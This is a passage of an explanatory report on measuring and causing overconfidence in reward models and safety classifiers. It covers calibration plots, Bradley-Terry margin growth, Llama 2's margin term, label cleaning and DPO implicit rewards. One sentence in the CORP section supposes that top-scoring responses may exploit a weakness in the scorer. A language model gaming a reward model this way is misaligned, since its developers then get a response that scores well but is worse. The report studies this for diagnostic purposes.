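*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows how unstable binning can be. With 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger, using nine, ten or eleven equal-width bins produced three very different diagrams. The paper's alternative, the CORP diagram, determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the prediction rises, and uses isotonic regression to fit the best non-decreasing curve.

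The algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, is simple. It goes through the outcomes in order of prediction, and wherever the observed share falls from one group to the next, it merges the two groups and uses their joint share. It repeats this until no falls remain. CORP starts from single cases, but the ten bins of the example are enough to illustrate the steps. The share falls from 0.25 to 0.14 between the second and third bins, so the algorithm merges them into one group with 3 unsafe responses out of 15, or 0.20. The remaining falls disappear in the same way:

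| Merged bins | Mean prediction | Observed share after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3–0.5 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The zigzag has become a staircase close to the diagonal. Invented data make this tidier than real data would, but the effect is typical.

CORP also adds two kinds of uncertainty band: consistency bands around the diagonal, which show how far a calibrated scorer's curve would stray from it by chance, and confidence bands around the fitted curve. Consistency bands are more useful for polarised scores because they are wide in the middle and very narrow at the ends, where a small departure from the diagonal matters.

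The diagram still uses probability axes, though, so the gap in the top bin remains 4.5 mm. If the highest-scoring responses are worse than those just below them, for example because they exploit a weakness in the scorer, the fit also hides this fall by merging the two groups into a flat step. Plotting the top end with ordinary bins is a useful check.

Dimitriadis and colleagues derive a measure of miscalibration from the same fit. It is the average loss of the original predictions minus the average loss after replacing each prediction with its fitted value. The choice of loss matters a great deal for polarised scores. Using the group means in the example, squared error (the Brier score) falls only from 0.059 to 0.057. Cross-entropy falls from 0.343 to 0.220, so more than a third of it is due to miscalibration. The reason is that cross-entropy charges 8.1 for an error at 0.9997 and 3.0 for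 one at 0.95, while squared error charges 1.00 and 0.90. (The fit and the measurement use the same data here, which flatters the fitted values slightly.)

### Log-odds axes

*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) plots the gap between observed frequency and prediction instead of the frequency itself. This makes small gaps easier to see, but it enlarges the noise in the middle of the plot just as much. Converting both axes to log-odds stretches only the ends. The raw scores are the predicted log-odds, and using them directly is best because rounding may have turned high probabilities into exactly 1.

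The diagonal still represents perfect calibration. In the example, the points follow it through the middle of the plot and then level off. Between predicted log-odds of 3.2 and 8.1, the observed values rise only from 2.2 to 3.1. The last point is well below the diagonal, even allowing for its 95% interval of about ±0.6. At 3.2, the classifier made four errors where 1.6 were expected, which could be chance.

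This plot shows more clearly than any other that the classifier's highest scores carry almost no extra information. A response that scores 8.1 is hardly more likely to be unsafe than one that scores 5.4, although its score implies odds about 15 times as high.

Wrong labels can also cause such a plateau. If 4% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect scorer's observed log-odds can't rise above ln(0.96/0.04), or 3.2. So the 24 apparent errors in the two outermost groups are the first to check for wrong labels.

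Log-odds plots have two drawbacks. A group without errors has infinite observed log-odds, so its point can't be plotted. You can instead draw an arrow upwards from the 3/n bound. For 280 cases without errors, the bound is an error rate of 1.1%, so the arrow starts at log-odds of 4.5. The axes also exaggerate differences that may not matter in use. If a system treats all scores above 0.9 alike, the difference between 0.95 and 0.9997 doesn't affect its decisions.

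This scale has a precedent in forensic science. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) fits an isotonic curve to comparison scores, converts the fitted probabilities to log-odds, and subtracts the log-odds implied by the mix of cases in the data. The result is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence separately from how common each outcome was in the sample. *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (2013) proves that this isotonic calibration is optimal whatever the prior probability. The subtraction is worth doing when the test set contains a much larger share of unsafe responses than real traffic does.

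### Cumulative differences

A cumulative plot needs no bins. The analyst sorts the n cases by predicted probability and computes, for each position k,

C_k = (1/n) × Σ (y_j − p_j), summing over the first k cases,

where y_j is 1 if the response is unsafe and 0 if not, and p_j is the prediction. The plot shows C_k against k/n. Its height has no direct meaning, but its slope over any stretch is the average gap between outcome and prediction there. A calibrated scorer produces a line that stays near zero.

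In the example, the line rises steadily to 0.021 over the first 46% of the axis (a slope of 0.045), fluctuates over the next 6%, and then falls to almost exactly zero (a slope of −0.045). It ends there because the classifier predicts about the right total number of unsafe responses and is wrong only in the confidence of its individual predictions.

The design suits polarised scores because every case takes up the same width. The 60 middle responses occupy 6% of the axis here, compared with 80% in the ordinary plot. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also give a test. For a calibrated scorer, the standard deviation of the final value is √(Σ p_j(1 − p_j)) / n, which is 0.0040 in the example, and the line's greatest distance from zero would average about 1.25 times this. In the example that distance is 0.023, nearly six times the standard deviation, which would almost never happen by chance if the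 scorer were calibrated.

They tried the cumulative plot with an image classifier, ResNet18, run on the 1.28 million pictures in the ImageNet training set. A third of the pictures had a confidence of 0.97 or more, and only the cumulative plot showed that the classifier was well calibrated on these. The plot can therefore reveal calibration where many scores are crowded at one end, but the result is little evidence of how well ResNet18 is calibrated on new pictures, because these pictures were its training data.

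The slope of the plot is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show how large the error rate is relative to the prediction. The three groups at the top of the example have similar slopes, from −0.04 to −0.06, although errors are 2.5 times as common as predicted in one and more than 140 times as common in another. The order of tied predictions is arbitrary, and sorting them by label, even by accident, creates a false peak. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues put ties in random order.

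### Accuracy against margin

For reward models, the simplest plot has the absolute margin |Δ| on the horizontal axis and the share of correctly ordered pairs on the vertical one. The reference line is the curve σ(|Δ|), which takes the place of the diagonal. A classifier's scores work too, with |z| in place of |Δ|. Folding the example in this way gives:

| Size of score | Responses | Errors | Accuracy | Reference curve |
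|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 60 | 19 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 2.2–4.6 | 80 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 4.6–6.9 | 300 | 15 | 0.95 | 0.9955 |
| Above 6.9 | 560 | 24 | 0.957 | 0.9997 |

The horizontal axis spreads out the extreme scores, and the vertical axis remains an easy-to-read percentage. The plot shows that accuracy stops improving at about 0.95. However, the reference curve is almost flat beyond a margin of 5, so readers can't tell a justified 0.999 from an unjustified one. Folding also combines the two ends, so a classifier that was overconfident only about unsafe responses would look the same as one that was moderately overconfident about both safe and unsafe responses.

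In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used this plot to check whether their reward models, which they call preference models, predicted crowdworkers' choices as accurately as the models' score margins implied. The workers had chosen the more helpful of two responses in some conversations and the more harmful in others. Models trained and tested on the helpfulness data alone were very well calibrated, with accuracy close to the reference curve. Models trained on a mixture of both kinds of data were slightly under-confident, meaning their accuracy was a little higher than their margins implied.

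The test was large compared with today's benchmarks. To get better statistics, Bai and colleagues held back 35% of the data, about 49,000 of 140,000 comparisons, instead of their usual 5%. But they had left out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, which removed many near-ties. With those included, the same models would probably have looked overconfident.

Bai and colleagues limit the result to responses like those in the training data and to the range of scores they tested. They also applied the models to a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and plotted the predictions of the largest, which had 52 billion parameters. Most were right, but three were confidently wrong. In all three, the better response was an admission of ignorance and the worse one was fluent but misleading. A person had written both responses in the worst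 of these cases, whereas the training data contained only text from models. A model can therefore follow the reference curve closely on its own test set and still favour the wrong response by a large margin on other data.

A margin plot also combines pairs of good responses with pairs of bad ones. When Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both scores exceeded a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They suggest this is because good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high scores tend to be close together. Close scores would lower accuracy even without miscalibration. To separate the effects, one can draw the margin plot once for pairs with high average scores and once for pairs with low ones, after removing each prompt's offset if there are enough responses to estimate it.

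More recent reward models don't always produce margins that fit the reference curve. *WildReward* trains on users' reactions in four grades and gives scores from 1 to 4, so its largest possible margin is 3. The curve gives only 0.95 for that margin, so a fair comparison requires fitting a scale first. The paper fits the scale on half of its test pairs and measures calibration on the other half. It also plots accuracy for all pairs whose margin exceeds a threshold, together with the share of pairs that remain. This plot is smoother than one with separate bins because each point includes all the pairs to its right, but this can also hide a group of badly overconfident pairs in the middle of the range among better ones further out.

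### Which panels to draw, and in what order to read them

Four panels are enough for most purposes:

1. **A histogram of the raw scores, or of the margins for a pairwise model.** Read it before anything else, because it shows where the data are and which parts of the other panels deserve attention. In the example, 94% of the responses have a score beyond ±2.2.
2. **A table of errors at the ends.** For each extreme group, give the number of cases, the errors predicted and the errors observed. The example has 47 errors where the classifier predicted 4.7. If there are no errors, give the 3/n bound instead.
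3. **A log-odds plot with 95% intervals.** This shows whether higher scores still mean anything. For a pairwise model, accuracy against margin can take its place, and it is easier to explain to people who don't use log-odds.
4. **A cumulative plot.** Read this last, to see how much of the data a problem affects and whether the middle has one of its own.

If readers expect a conventional plot, the CORP diagram with its consistency bands is the best replacement, provided that the histogram is printed underneath. Any reported ECE should have the error rate next to it and come with the number of bins, how their boundaries were chosen and how they were weighted.

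## Causes in reward-model training: loss, data and scale

The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training widens the margin on any pair whose label the model can reproduce. The margin has a finite best value only when labels disagree, and several common training choices remove or hide that disagreement.

### The outward push

The loss for a pair with margin Δ is log(1 + e^-Δ), and its derivative with respect to Δ is −σ(−Δ). Training therefore pushes the margin up with strength σ(−Δ), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, and never reaches zero. The push is strongest for pairs in the wrong order, where it approaches 1 as the margin becomes more negative, so Roitman isn't quite right that the gradients are largest for pairs with similar scores.

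To see how fast a margin grows, suppose that it can move freely and that training proceeds at a constant rate η:

dΔ/dt = η / (1 + e^Δ).

Multiplying through by 1 + e^Δ and integrating from a margin of 0 gives

Δ + e^Δ − 1 = ηt.

Once Δ is large, e^Δ is much larger than the other terms on the left, so Δ ≈ ln(ηt). The margin grows as the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in time adds about 2.3 to the margin.

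| Margin | Training time needed (in units of 1/η) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 152 |
| 10 | 22,035 |

This describes plain gradient descent on a pair that the model can always order correctly. In a real network all pairs share the same weights, so η differs between pairs and changes during training. Most developers also use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradient. When nearly all pairs are in the right order, this division cancels much of the shrinkage, and margins can grow faster than the logarithm. (Direct preference optimisation applies the same loss to implicit rewards, so the push exists there too.)

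### The limit set by disagreement

Now suppose that many people label the same pair and a fraction q of them prefer A. The average loss is

−q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ),

and its derivative is σ(Δ) − q. This is zero when σ(Δ) = q, so the best margin is

Δ* = log(q / (1 − q)).

| Share preferring A | Best margin |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 |
| 75% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 100% | No limit |

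A few dissenting labels are enough to limit the margin, because their gradient doesn't shrink as the margin grows. At a margin of 5 with 10% dissent, the majority's gradient towards a larger margin is 0.9 × 0.0067, or 0.006. The minority's gradient towards a smaller margin is 0.1 × 0.993, or 0.099, which is 16 times as large.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state an assumption about labellers that leads to this model. Each response has a fixed value, to which each labeller adds a personal bias, and the difference between a labeller's biases for two responses follows a standard logistic distribution that is the same for every prompt. The spread of these biases therefore sets the unit of the model's scores. The spread is large compared with differences in quality on questions of taste, but it may be tiny on questions of fact,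 where wide margins can be correct.

### One label per pair

Most training pairs have few labels. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had taken part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in one comparison. The observed agreement for that pair is then 100%, whatever people in general think, so its score margin has no limit.

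In this case, the similarity between pairs limits the margin. Suppose a model can't tell 100 pairs apart, and the longer response is labelled as better in 75 of them. The model must give every pair the same margin between the longer and shorter responses, and the training loss is lowest when that margin is 1.1. But a large model may pick up incidental details, such as a name or an unusual phrase, that identify the 25 exceptions. It can then order all 100 pairs correctly, after which multiplying every score by a constant greater than 1 lowers the training loss on every pair.

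The memorised details are useless for new pairs, but the multiplication affects them as well. If the model gives new pairs a margin of 5 and is right about 75% of them, its average loss is

0.75 × 0.0067 + 0.25 × 5.007 = 1.26.

A model that gave every pair 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one with a margin of 1.1 would have a loss of 0.56. The loss on held-out data can therefore rise far above the 0.69 from guessing while ranking accuracy stays the same.

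Cleaning the data can remove disagreement too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators rated most pairs on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The developers kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, then discarded pairs whose three ratings spanned more than two points or whose average rounded to zero. This left only pairs whose three ratings all favoured the same response. Ratings that favour different responses can span two points or less only if they are a mix of −1s and 1s, and the average of three such ratings rounds to zero. The developers' measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878.

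This changes what the model learns to predict. Suppose each annotator prefers A with a probability of 75%, and exactly three people judge each pair. Among the unanimous panels, the share favouring A is

0.75³ / (0.75³ + 0.25³) = 96.4%,

so the best margin rises from 1.1 to 3.3. A model trained on these labels can be perfectly calibrated for unanimous panels and still be badly overconfident about what one person will choose.

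### When the pooled scores split

Wide margins don't necessarily produce two groups in a histogram that pools many prompts, because the midpoint between a pair's two scores can vary from prompt to prompt. If every pair has the same margin and the midpoints follow a normal distribution, the pooled histogram has two peaks only when the margin is more than twice the standard deviation of the midpoints.

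Multiplying all the scores by a constant can't create a split, because it increases the margins and the spread of the midpoints by the same factor. The margins have to grow relative to that spread, which is likely when the same features separate good responses from bad ones across prompts. The score is a weighted sum of the features in the hidden state. If correct solutions in algebra and geometry share a feature that wrong ones lack, a larger weight on it raises the scores of all the correct solutions relative to all the wrong ones. Other qualities depend on the prompt. Brevity may improve a definition and spoil a story, so the model has to rely on different features for the two prompts, and no shared feature groups the good responses together.

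A reward model's scores can span a wide range without separating preferred from rejected responses. On RewardBench, the scores of Wang and colleagues' best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, yet a response scoring −15 was as likely to be preferred as rejected. Some of that spread may come from a final step that multiplied the change in the model's weights by 1.52.

Safety is a better candidate for shared features. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the reward models behind Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including one for safety. The basic version of the safety model chose the response labellers preferred 93% of the time when one response was safe and the other unsafe, but only 56% of the time when both were safe. It had evidently learned to recognise unsafe text and little else. Adding a loss term for the absolute label, safe or unsafe, raised the share of unsafe responses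 scoring below zero from 73% to 90%. This term gives all prompts a common zero, which directly encourages a split between safe and unsafe scores. The comparison doesn't include the share of safe responses below zero, so it doesn't show how well the scores separated safe from unsafe responses.

### The Llama 2 margin experiment

The phrase "binary split pattern" comes from an experiment with the helpfulness reward model. Annotators had stated how strongly they preferred the chosen response, in four grades. Touvron and colleagues used these grades to subtract a number m inside the sigmoid:

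loss = −log σ(Δ − m).

The term m in the loss was meant to teach the model to score responses further apart the more they differed. The table compares two sets of values for m with the ordinary loss, and its last three columns give ranking accuracy in per cent.

| Stated preference | Small m | Large m | Ordinary loss | With small m | With large m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
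| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| Average | | | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

In the histograms of test scores, the margin term pushed the scores outwards into two groups, and larger values of m had a stronger effect. Touvron and colleagues concluded that calibration needed further work, because reinforcement-learning algorithms can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

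The half-point gain in accuracy was small for such a visible change. The developers held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 weekly batches. If all 14,000 pairs went into this test, each average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the gain may be due to chance. The larger m also did no better than the smaller one on average.

This experiment is often the first evidence of polarised reward scores that people see. Because it concerns the margin term, it doesn't show that the ordinary loss splits scores on its own. The preference models that Bai and colleagues trained with that loss were close to calibrated on helpfulness data. Touvron and colleagues also call their reward models "well calibrated" overall, meaning that average scores rose with human quality ratings on a seven-point scale. That trend doesn't show whether the models' predicted preference probabilities were accurate.

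### Why a margin term miscalibrates

With the extra term, σ(Δ − m) takes the place of σ(Δ) in the loss. Training brings this quantity to q, so the best margin becomes

Δ* = m + log(q / (1 − q)).

With m = 3 and 90% agreement, the best margin is 3 + 2.2 = 5.2, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 99.4%. Subtracting m again before applying the sigmoid would correct this, but m comes from a human rating, which new pairs don't have.

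The formula is a simplification, because it treats m as a fixed bonus for A. In the Llama 2 loss, a label in favour of B has its own m, which pushes the other way. If both sides state equally strong preferences, the best margin satisfies

q σ(m − Δ) = (1 − q) σ(m + Δ).

For m = 3 and 90% agreement the solution is 5.08, which still means 99.4%. The difference matters more for close calls. When people are evenly divided, the best margin is 0 and not 3. Solving the equation for other cases gives:

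| Share preferring A | Stated probability, m = 1 | Stated probability, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 91% |
| 75% | 86% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.4% |

Setting m = 3 polarises scores by design, because it pushes the model's confidence close to certainty whenever more than a slight majority of people prefer one response. Llama 2 used this value only for pairs rated "significantly better". People agree more often on those pairs, so the 60% row overstates the harm for them.

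### Adaptive and scaled margins

Later methods calculate m without annotator ratings. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, plotted the margins of three reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and found most of them close to zero. They took this as a sign that the models lacked confidence, which training should correct. But the most accurate model ranked only 72% of pairs correctly. That accuracy justifies typical margins of only about 1, so the margins near zero may have been right.

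The method subtracts the current training batch's average margin, μ, from every margin Δ below that average, so the target rises as the margins grow. If the training code treats μ as a constant when it computes gradients, the gradient for a below-average pair has size σ(μ − Δ), which is always more than 0.5. For these pairs, the gradient therefore no longer fades as margins widen, as it does under the ordinary loss.

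Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, built a reward model for chatbots that play characters. Their m is the log-probability that the model itself, used as a text generator, gives to the preferred response, minus the log-probability it gives to the rejected one. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so in the formula as written, a difference of 0.1 per token over 100 tokens makes m equal to 10. When the rejected response is more probable, m is negative and the required margin shrinks. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over the ordinary loss in ranking preferences. That result doesn't measure calibration, and σ(Δ) is hard to interpret as a probability when m varies this much.

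Wang and colleagues tried multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3) instead of subtracting a term inside the sigmoid. The best margin stays at log(q / (1 − q)) if both sides feel equally strongly, because the factor applies to all labels alike, but it shifts if the strengths differ. For example, if 75% of labellers call A much better (3) and 25% call B slightly better (1), A's weighted share is 2.25/2.5, or 90%.

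The two methods also differ for pairs everyone agrees on. Multiplying the loss by 3 has the same effect as training three times as long, which adds ln 3, or 1.1, to the margin. Subtracting 3 inside the sigmoid eventually adds 3 to the margin, as much as training 20 times as long would.

On RewardBench, the scaled loss reached 92.7%, against 91.5% for both the ordinary loss and the version with a margin term. With a better starting model, the scaled loss reached 93.7%, the ordinary loss 92.7% and the margin version 93.0%. Wang and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report, so small differences are weak evidence. Still, for anyone who has strength ratings and wants usable probabilities, scaling the loss is a better choice than subtracting a margin, because it didn't lower accuracy here and it distorts the optimum less.

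### The evidence on scale

When people attribute polarisation to scale, they may mean a larger model, more preference pairs or more passes over the same pairs, and these have different effects.

**Model size.** A larger model that ranks more pairs correctly should have wider margins, but only modestly wider. *CodeScaler* (2026) trained programming reward models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which scored 78.8%, 82.9% and 84.1% on the RM-Bench test. If confidence matched accuracy, the margin would be 1.3 for the smallest model and 1.7 for the largest. Larger models aren't always more accurate. *RM-R1* (2025) cites two families of reward models in which versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat those with 20 or 27 billion.

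Larger models may memorise more labels, so that disagreement among the labels no longer limits how extreme their scores become. *RewardUQ* comes closest to testing this. It measured accuracy and calibration for reward models of different sizes and concluded that size and the choice of starting model had the greatest influence on performance. However, better performance doesn't necessarily mean more extreme scores, and its training loss for ensembles includes two terms that constrain scores and weights.

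Qin and colleagues found broader margin distributions in their better models. But the smallest, Pythia-410M, belongs to a different family from the two Llama models, so size wasn't the only difference. No published experiment appears to vary only the size of a reward model and report the spread of its margins.

**Number of pairs.** A single pass over more data takes more updates, which gives margins more time to grow. A larger dataset also contains more similar pairs with conflicting labels, which makes memorising harder. It is not known which effect is larger. Touvron and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they added data, up to more than a million comparisons, but they plotted only accuracy.

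A reward model doesn't need a large dataset to produce very widely spread scores. Wang and colleagues trained on 6,766 pairs in a single pass with batches of 128, which is only 53 updates. Their model's scores still reached −33.5, though it had 70 billion parameters and went through the weight-exaggerating step mentioned above.

The type of data may matter more than the amount. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on web pages about mathematics. They cut each text in two and treated the true continuation as preferred to those of all other texts in the batch. Many of these alternatives come from unrelated pages and are easy to reject, so the labels rarely conflict and the margins can grow almost without limit. Fan and colleagues warn that such weak labels can inflate scores and produce overconfident margins based on accidental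 patterns.

**Repeated passes.** The evidence that scale contributes to polarised scores is strongest here, though still indirect. Touvron and colleagues trained for one epoch (a single pass over the data) because longer training had led to overfitting. Wang and colleagues report that more than one epoch gave a "drastically higher validation loss" and a lower RewardBench score. Widening margins on memorised pairs could explain the higher loss, but so could the fall in accuracy. Separating the two requires the spread of the margins at each epoch, which neither team reports. No such measurement from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist.

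Developers can easily check their own models by recording the standard deviation of the margins and the ranking accuracy on held-out pairs at every saved checkpoint. If the margins keep widening after accuracy has stopped improving, the extra confidence is unjustified.

### Regularisers that hold scores in

**Score centring** comes in two forms with different effects. *RewardUQ* penalises the square of the sum of a pair's scores, as *Helping or Herding?* did. With the scores written as c ± Δ/2, this is

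(s_A + s_B)² = 4c²,

which contains no Δ. It fixes the offset and leaves the margin free to grow. Fan and colleagues penalise the squares of the individual scores:

s_A² + s_B² = 2c² + Δ²/2.

This version also restrains the margin, and it gives even a unanimous pair a finite optimum.

Fan and colleagues found that the average gain on RewardBench 2 was 7.7 points when they trained with their penalty and 6.4 without it. The difference was clearer when the reward model had to pick the best of several answers to school mathematics problems. With the penalty, accuracy rose with the number of candidates and then levelled off. Without it, accuracy peaked with few candidates and later fell below that of a random choice, possibly because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer with an extreme score. This is good evidence that moderate scores can be useful, but it doesn't test calibration.

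**Label smoothing** replaces each certain label with a slightly uncertain one. If ε is the weight given to the opposite label, the model's target changes from q to ε + (1 − 2ε)q. A unanimous pair then has a best margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.9 for ε = 0.05.

Neither method ensures calibration. The next table shows the probabilities a model would output if it could exactly match the share of labels for every pair. The strength of the squared-score penalty is its coefficient in the loss.

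| Regulariser | 75% prefer A | 90% prefer A | 100% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or squared sum | 75% | 90% | Towards 100% |
| Squared scores, strength 0.01 | 74% | 88% | 97% |
| Squared scores, strength 0.1 | 68% | 78% | 84% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 72.5% | 86% | 95% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 70% | 82% | 90% |

Both pull every probability towards 50%, including those that were already right. This may offset some of an overfitted model's overconfidence, but too much of it makes the model underconfident. Smoothing gives exactly the right probabilities only if the labels the model is compared with in use are wrong at rate ε and the training labels are correct.

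**Weight decay** shrinks all weights slightly at each update. In principle it limits margins much as the squared-score penalty does, but reward-model training is so short that it has hardly any effect. Touvron and colleagues used the base model's optimiser settings, which include a decay of 0.1, and a learning rate of at most 0.00001, so each update shrinks the weights by at most one part in a million. Even one pass through all 2.9 million comparisons in their combined data, in batches of 512, would take only about 5,700 updates and shrink the weights by less than 0.6% in total.

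A reward model starts from a trained language model, and much stronger weight decay can undo that training by pulling the weights towards zero. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), which adds a reward output to a chat model, instead penalises the distance from the starting weights. *RewardUQ* includes a similar penalty.

**Early stopping** works mainly by preventing memorisation. It has little effect on pairs that the model already orders correctly, because their margins grow with the logarithm of training time, so halving that time lowers them by only 0.7. Developers should pick the checkpoint by its loss on held-out pairs, because ranking accuracy doesn't reveal inflated margins.

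Some newer methods change the objective to rule out or penalise extreme probabilities. The graded objective in *WildReward* limits the range of the scores. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry training. It adds a penalty for moving away from a prior distribution, and the force of this penalty grows in proportion to 1/(1 − p) as the predicted probability p approaches 1. The paper proves that the optimal probability is then always below 1. This optimum depends on the prior and the penalty's strength, so it need not equal the share of people who prefer the response.

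## Causes in preference optimisation

Preference optimisation changes the language model itself, and people often use the resulting model as a scorer. A model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) can serve as a reward model, and a chatbot tuned by reinforcement learning as a judge. Both can give extreme scores even if no separate reward model has inflated margins. Developers also train new models on older models' scores and labels, which can pass on extreme values.

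### The implicit reward adds up over tokens

DPO trains a language model, called the policy, directly on preference pairs. The policy then implies a reward for every response. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, give the formula as

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model (usually the same model before DPO), and β is a constant that developers choose, such as 0.05 or 0.1. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm turns the reward into a sum over tokens:

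r(x, y) = β Σ [log π(token) − log π_ref(token)].

Suppose two responses have 200 tokens each, and the log-ratio per token is on average 0.5 higher in the preferred one. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 200 × 0.5 = 10, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability of 0.99995. Without β, the margin would be 100. The same gap per token gives very different results at other lengths:

| Tokens per response | Margin with β = 0.1 | Probability | Margin without β |
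|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 5 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 25 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.99995 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 − 2 × 10^-22 | 500 |

Published scores sometimes leave out β. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark of how well reward models follow different users' preferences, scores DPO models with the plain sum of log-ratios. This doesn't affect the rankings, but anyone converting such scores to probabilities must first multiply them by the β used in training.

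Even after scaling by β, a small error per token matters in long responses. The better of the two DPO models in the benchmark ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, which would justify a typical margin of only about 0.2. The benchmark's responses average about 800 tokens, so for a model with β = 0.1, that margin is a gap of less than 0.003 per token.

The DPO loss depends on the total margin, so training on long responses should in principle produce smaller gaps per token. However, the policy uses the same weights for short and long responses. If it learns a change of style that adds 0.005 per token to the margin, this adds 0.25 over 50 tokens and 5 over 1,000.

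When two responses differ in length, summing their per-token log-ratios can give one a higher score for that reason alone. If both average −0.03 per token, a 100-token response scores −3 and a 300-token response scores −9, so the shorter one scores 6 points higher. If the average were positive, the longer one would score higher.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) provide indirect evidence of the scale of these scores in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. They subtracted 0.001 points per character from reward-model scores to offset a preference for long responses. This noticeably improved the accuracy of ordinary reward models on RewardBench but had no effect on most of the 46 DPO models they tested. They attribute the lack of effect to the large absolute values of the log-ratios. About 60% of the benchmark's pairs differ in length by less than 600 characters, so for most pairs the penalty changes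 the margin by less than 0.6. The result suggests that the DPO models' margins were usually larger than 0.6, but not how much larger. The DPO scores were also noisy because some of the reference models were unavailable.

Large implicit margins are hard to reach for short responses. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained reward models and DPO models on the same summarisation data, using three model sizes and four random seeds. The DPO models had lower validation accuracy in every case. One explanation they offer is that a reward model can easily change its score through its final linear layer, while DPO has to change the log-probabilities of many tokens by a large amount. Their preferred summaries had a median of 32 tokens and β was 0.05, so a margin of 1 required a gap of about 0.6 per token. With 800 tokens, a gap of 0.025 per token would have been enough.

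### Why both rewards can fall

In the same experiment, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses generally fell during training. The loss depends only on the difference between them, so the margin can still grow. For example, suppose the summed log-ratio falls from 0 to −20 for the preferred response and from 0 to −120 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the rewards are −2 and −12, and the margin is again 10.

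Log-probabilities can't exceed 0 but have no lower limit, so the implicit reward can rise only so far for the chosen response but can fall indefinitely for the rejected one. For example, a 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token under the reference model has a total of −200. The policy can raise this to 0 at most, so with β = 0.1 the implicit reward can't exceed 20. The chosen and rejected responses also tend to share words and phrasing, so lowering the probability of one often lowers that of the other.

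There is a more general reason too. The average implicit reward over responses sampled from the reference model is

Σ π_ref(y) × β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative, so this average reward is never positive, and it falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. If the training pairs are typical samples from the reference model, their rewards should fall on average. (The summaries in this experiment came from a mixture of other models, so the formula explains the fall there only in part.)

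A negative implicit reward means that the policy is less likely than the reference model to write the response. This can be true of both responses in a pair, so a negative reward doesn't mean that a response is bad. Applying the sigmoid to single implicit rewards would make nearly all of them look like confident rejections.

### Unanimous preferences and the KL penalty

For an ordinary reward model, a pair on which everyone agrees has no finite best margin. Azar and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this has a further consequence in DPO, where the margin also determines how far the policy moves. If a share q of people prefer one response, the loss is lowest when the difference between the two summed log-ratios is

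log(q / (1 − q)) / β.

| Share preferring the response | Difference at β = 0.1 | Difference at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 22 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.6 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

β is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model, and in the first three rows a tenfold increase in β reduces the difference tenfold. In the last row, β has no effect because the optimum requires an infinite reward difference, which the policy can reach only by giving the rejected response a probability of zero. Pairs with a single label also count as unanimous, but in practice short training and conflicting labels on similar pairs keep the difference finite.

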